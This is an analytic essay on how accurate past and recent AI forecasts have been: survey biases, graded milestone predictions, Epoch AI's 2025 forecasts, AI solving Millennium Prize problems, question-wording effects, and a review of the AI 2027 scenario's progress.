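Surveys should suffer less from these effects. Answering takes little effort, respondents are usually anonymous, and most decide whether to take part before they see the question about AI timelines. AI Impacts therefore estimated the size of the publication bias by comparing survey medians with public statements from similar people. Four comparisons gave a definite difference:

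| Survey | Survey median | Median of similar statements | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | +11 |
| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference | 2040 | 2033 | +7 |
| Bainbridge, mostly "others" | 2085 | 2062 | +23 |

Three more surveys had mixed groups of respondents, and their medians fell inside the range that the statements suggested.

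AI Impacts summarised the gap as "on the order of a decade" on its dataset page and as "less than a decade" on its page about publication biases. The four differences average about ten years, but this depends heavily on Bainbridge's survey. AI Impacts compared that survey with a median of 2062 for "others", although its median for others since 2000 is 2101. Using 2101 would make the survey's date 16 years earlier than that of the statements instead of 23 years later. Without Bainbridge, the average difference is about five years, so "less than a decade" seems the better summary.

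Even that figure is rough. Only 21 people answered the AGI-09 survey, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. AI Impacts counts Alexander Kruel's interviews as both surveys and statements, so those two comparisons partly compare the same answers with themselves. The true gap may also be larger, because surveys often ask directly for the even-odds year, and a minPY can fall later than that.

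Surveys do not remove the bias caused by who enters the field, either. A survey at an AGI conference reaches people who have already chosen to work on AGI. Michie's 1972 poll was not limited to such people, so its more pessimistic answers are more informative.

The search for predictions may have narrowed the sample further. Three groups supply about 70% of the edited collection. By Muehlhauser's count, Kruel's interviewees made 23 of its predictions, the 1990s futurists made 18 and the earliest AI scientists made only 5.

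Many of the futurists knew each other from mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI, which paid for the original search and created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Muehlhauser suspected that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found a fairly different set of predictions. In his own reading, he came across several that the collection had missed.

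## Forecasts with known outcomes and what they imply for scenarios

Many individual dates must be off by decades, but AI Impacts guessed that past AI predictions were still fairly informative as a group, though less reliable than many other kinds of prediction. It also guessed that they tended to be too early, by less than a decade for public statements and by around two decades for unusually optimistic groups. It noted that experts predict some things very well, such as the outcomes of chemical reactions, so the poor reputation of expert forecasting does not settle how well experts predict AI.

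This verdict can't yet be checked against the arrival of human-level AI, which hasn't happened. But forecasters have since predicted dates for many smaller milestones, and quite a few of those dates have passed.

### Milestones from the 2016 and 2022 surveys

Besides human-level AI, the 2016 ESPAI asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. The writer Scott Alexander graded the answers in mid-2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. For each milestone, he compared the year by which the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of success with the year in which AI first succeeded.

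Half of the milestones had no result yet, because AI had not reached them and their forecast dates had not passed. Among the rest, Alexander counted six dates that were too early and six that were too late. (The years in his table suggest seven or eight were too early, but this hardly changes the balance.) No date had yet proved wrong by much more than five years. Researchers had named the right year, 2023, for the history essay. Their worst forecast was for Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would have mastered by then.

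AI Impacts asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, this time to mostly different people, and the answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than predicted, and none came on time or late. For eight of the nine, researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon. Some of the milestones had already been reached before the survey. The program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the median respondent expected AI to play that well in 2027.

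Respondents may have been confused by questions about tasks AI had already completed, but that would not explain their forecasts for five other milestones that had not yet been reached. They placed these four to ten years away, and by Alexander's account ChatGPT reached them when it came out three months after the survey closed.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which is halfway between predicting the same date and predicting the same number of years away. This is a mild form of fixed period bias, and it can look like skill. If AI manages moderately hard tasks in 2023, someone who always puts such tasks six or seven years away would be about right in 2016 but five or six years too late in 2022.

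People who forecast as a hobby or a profession do somewhat better. Alexander cites a comparison of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession in both groups, but the improvement was about 70% as large for the AI questions (0.88 points, compared with 1.25). AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or the site's questions about it may be harder.

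### Forecasts for 2025

In a more recent test covering a single year, Epoch AI assessed 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. These people were the mostly junior group described above, who gave early dates for human-level AI. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
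| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath result is impressive because the best score was only 2% when the survey opened (a new model soon raised it to 24%). The Cybench forecast was 20 percentage points too low, partly because some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. Many respondents expected revenue to keep growing two- to threefold a year, as it had in the past, but it grew closer to fivefold.

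The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

So a group that expected fast progress was about right on benchmarks, too low on money and too high on public concern.

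### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest known miss is in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved questions as Millennium Prize problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked LEAP's 339 experts whether AI would solve one of the others or substantially assist in solving it. The median forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

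Other forecasts gave similar or later dates. A December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem of this kind, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, though that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

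In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the problems by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result, and Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, noted that OpenAI had set thousands of AI agents to work on it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, also with AI. There is a dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes result. It matters for questions that require AI to work alone, but much less for LEAP's, which counts substantial assistance. (A panel of five mathematicians decides what qualifies, as Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains.)

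The median of 2054 was about 28 years too late. We can't tell from it what chance the researchers gave to success by 2026. If the yearly chance were constant, though, even odds over 30 years would imply a chance of 1 − 0.5^(1.75/30), or about 4%, for the 21 months between the survey and the Navier–Stokes result.

LEAP's forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 is easier to defend, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. A second solution within months makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. But the same advance in AI probably led to both solutions, so the second is not a fully separate miss.

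### Whether errors now lean late

Most of the other recent errors were also underestimates of progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks. LEAP's median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026.

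Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd has a stake in this conclusion because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also scored his own forecasts. Two of his five formal forecasts were wrong, both because they underestimated progress.

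This looks like the opposite of the bias toward early dates that AI Impacts expected. AI Impacts thought that people close to AGI work would give earlier dates than everyone else, and they still do. But it seems to have been wrong, at least for recent short-range questions, to treat the more cautious groups as more reliable.

The evidence that forecasters tend to expect AI progress too late is also weaker than it seems from the number of missed forecasts. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue. It did, so anyone who had expected a slowdown was late on many benchmarks at once, and dozens of late forecasts may therefore reflect one surprise. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

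Moving every forecast date earlier in response would be rash. Alexander warned in 2023 against correcting forecasts for a supposed bias in either direction, because forecasters already try to allow for such biases. His advice applies whether forecasts tend to be too late or, as AI Impacts described, too early.

### What short-range accuracy says about human-level AI

A good record on benchmarks would be more useful if it helped us choose between early and late dates for human-level AI. In Epoch AI's data it does not. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. (The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.)

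This makes sense if the two camps disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because most work lacks the tidy problems and clear feedback that benchmarks have.

The 2016 survey gives a more direct reason to doubt distant forecasts, including its respondents' date of 2061 for human-level AI. They did well on milestones due within a few years, but their median date for AI proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals was 2066. AI now proves theorems at that level, some 40 years sooner, although the full wording also requires AI to come up with the theorems itself, routinely and without help.

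### How the wording of a question moves the date

Forecasts of distant events also depend heavily on the form of the question. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of human-level AI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both forms, but the first group's answers produced the 17-year figure mentioned earlier and the second group's produced the 34-year figure. The second form also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

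A change in the event makes a bigger difference. Some respondents answered the usual ESPAI question, which concerns every task, and others answered one about every occupation. These are the median dates:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The order is hard to make sense of. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

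Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is very hard to automate may well have led them to give later dates.

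Only 7.6% of respondents reported having thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. The analysis also adds some uncertainty, because fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves requires several judgement calls (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The 69-year gap between the answers to the two questions is several times larger than either of the biases that AI Impacts estimated. Choosing to report that researchers expect human-level AI in 2047, rather than reporting their answer to the other question, therefore changes the forecast more than correcting for optimism would.

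Wording matters for whole scenarios too. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked which description the world would resemble most. On average, experts gave the rapid one a 23% chance of being the closest match. According to *Introducing LEAP*, that description includes AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The world could resemble it more than the other two even if most of its details didn't come true, so 23% is not the chance that the scenario happens.

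### What the record can test in a scenario

A scenario combines a date, an order of events and claims about what causes what. The forecasts above mostly test dates and provide little evidence about order and almost none about causes, so their accuracy on dates neither confirms nor refutes a scenario's reasoning.

*AI 2027* is a useful example because it is unusually specific. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company that builds AI to speed up its own AI research and goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario therefore includes a date, an order of steps from coding agents to superintelligence, and a main causal claim that automating AI research makes progress much faster.

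In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than predicted (74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%), while OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

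The 65% depends on how they combined the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, which they did not want to dominate the score. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete, an important measure, grew at 104% or 66% of the predicted pace. The 66% comes from a comparison with the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

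The scenario's rise to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project gave later dates, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Dividing the original 21 and 33 months by those figures puts the start between spring and autumn 2027 and the end between spring 2028 and early 2029.

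Its staff also moved their own forecasts later over the course of 2025. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The scenario showed 2027, the year they thought most likely, but their medians were already later, so their forecasts moved less than a comparison with 2027 suggests. For example, if someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and spreads the rest over later years, their most likely year is 2027 but their median falls after 2029.

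The grading is least informative about the scenario's main causal claim, that AI speeds up AI research, because there was only scattered evidence in early 2026 on the size of the speedup. In one controlled trial, software developers took longer when they could use AI tools, while Anthropic's staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed. The AI Futures Project judged this part of the scenario to be behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the initial speedup.

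### Detail, probability and preparation

The more steps a scenario has, the less likely it is to come true as written. If it has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten such steps, it is 11%. Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely than a bare claim because it is easier to imagine.

This is a good reason not to read a scenario as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the scenario's final outcome is unlikely, because events may lead there by another route. If the outcome still occurs in half of the cases where the five-step chain breaks, its total probability is 33% plus half of 67%, or about 66%.

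There is some evidence that careful scenario writers can get the order of events roughly right. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 now reads like a garbled but "basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. But the post was promoting that scenario's sequel, and people are more likely to remember a scenario that proved accurate than the many that did not.

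A scenario can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million pays for itself if the danger is more than 5% likely, so a scenario with an 11% chance can deserve a plan. Writing the scenario out also makes an author explain how each step leads to the next, and gives readers something to check. The AI Futures Project compares events with its own scenario, estimates how fast the world is moving through it, and shifts the remaining dates to match. This works only if the later events still happen in the order the scenario gives.

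The danger of a scenario is that people prepare only for that one story. *AI 2027* put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026, the AI Futures Project thought the real gap between the top American companies was at most two months. A plan that relied on the leader pausing for six months to make its models safe and still staying ahead would already have failed, even though most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.
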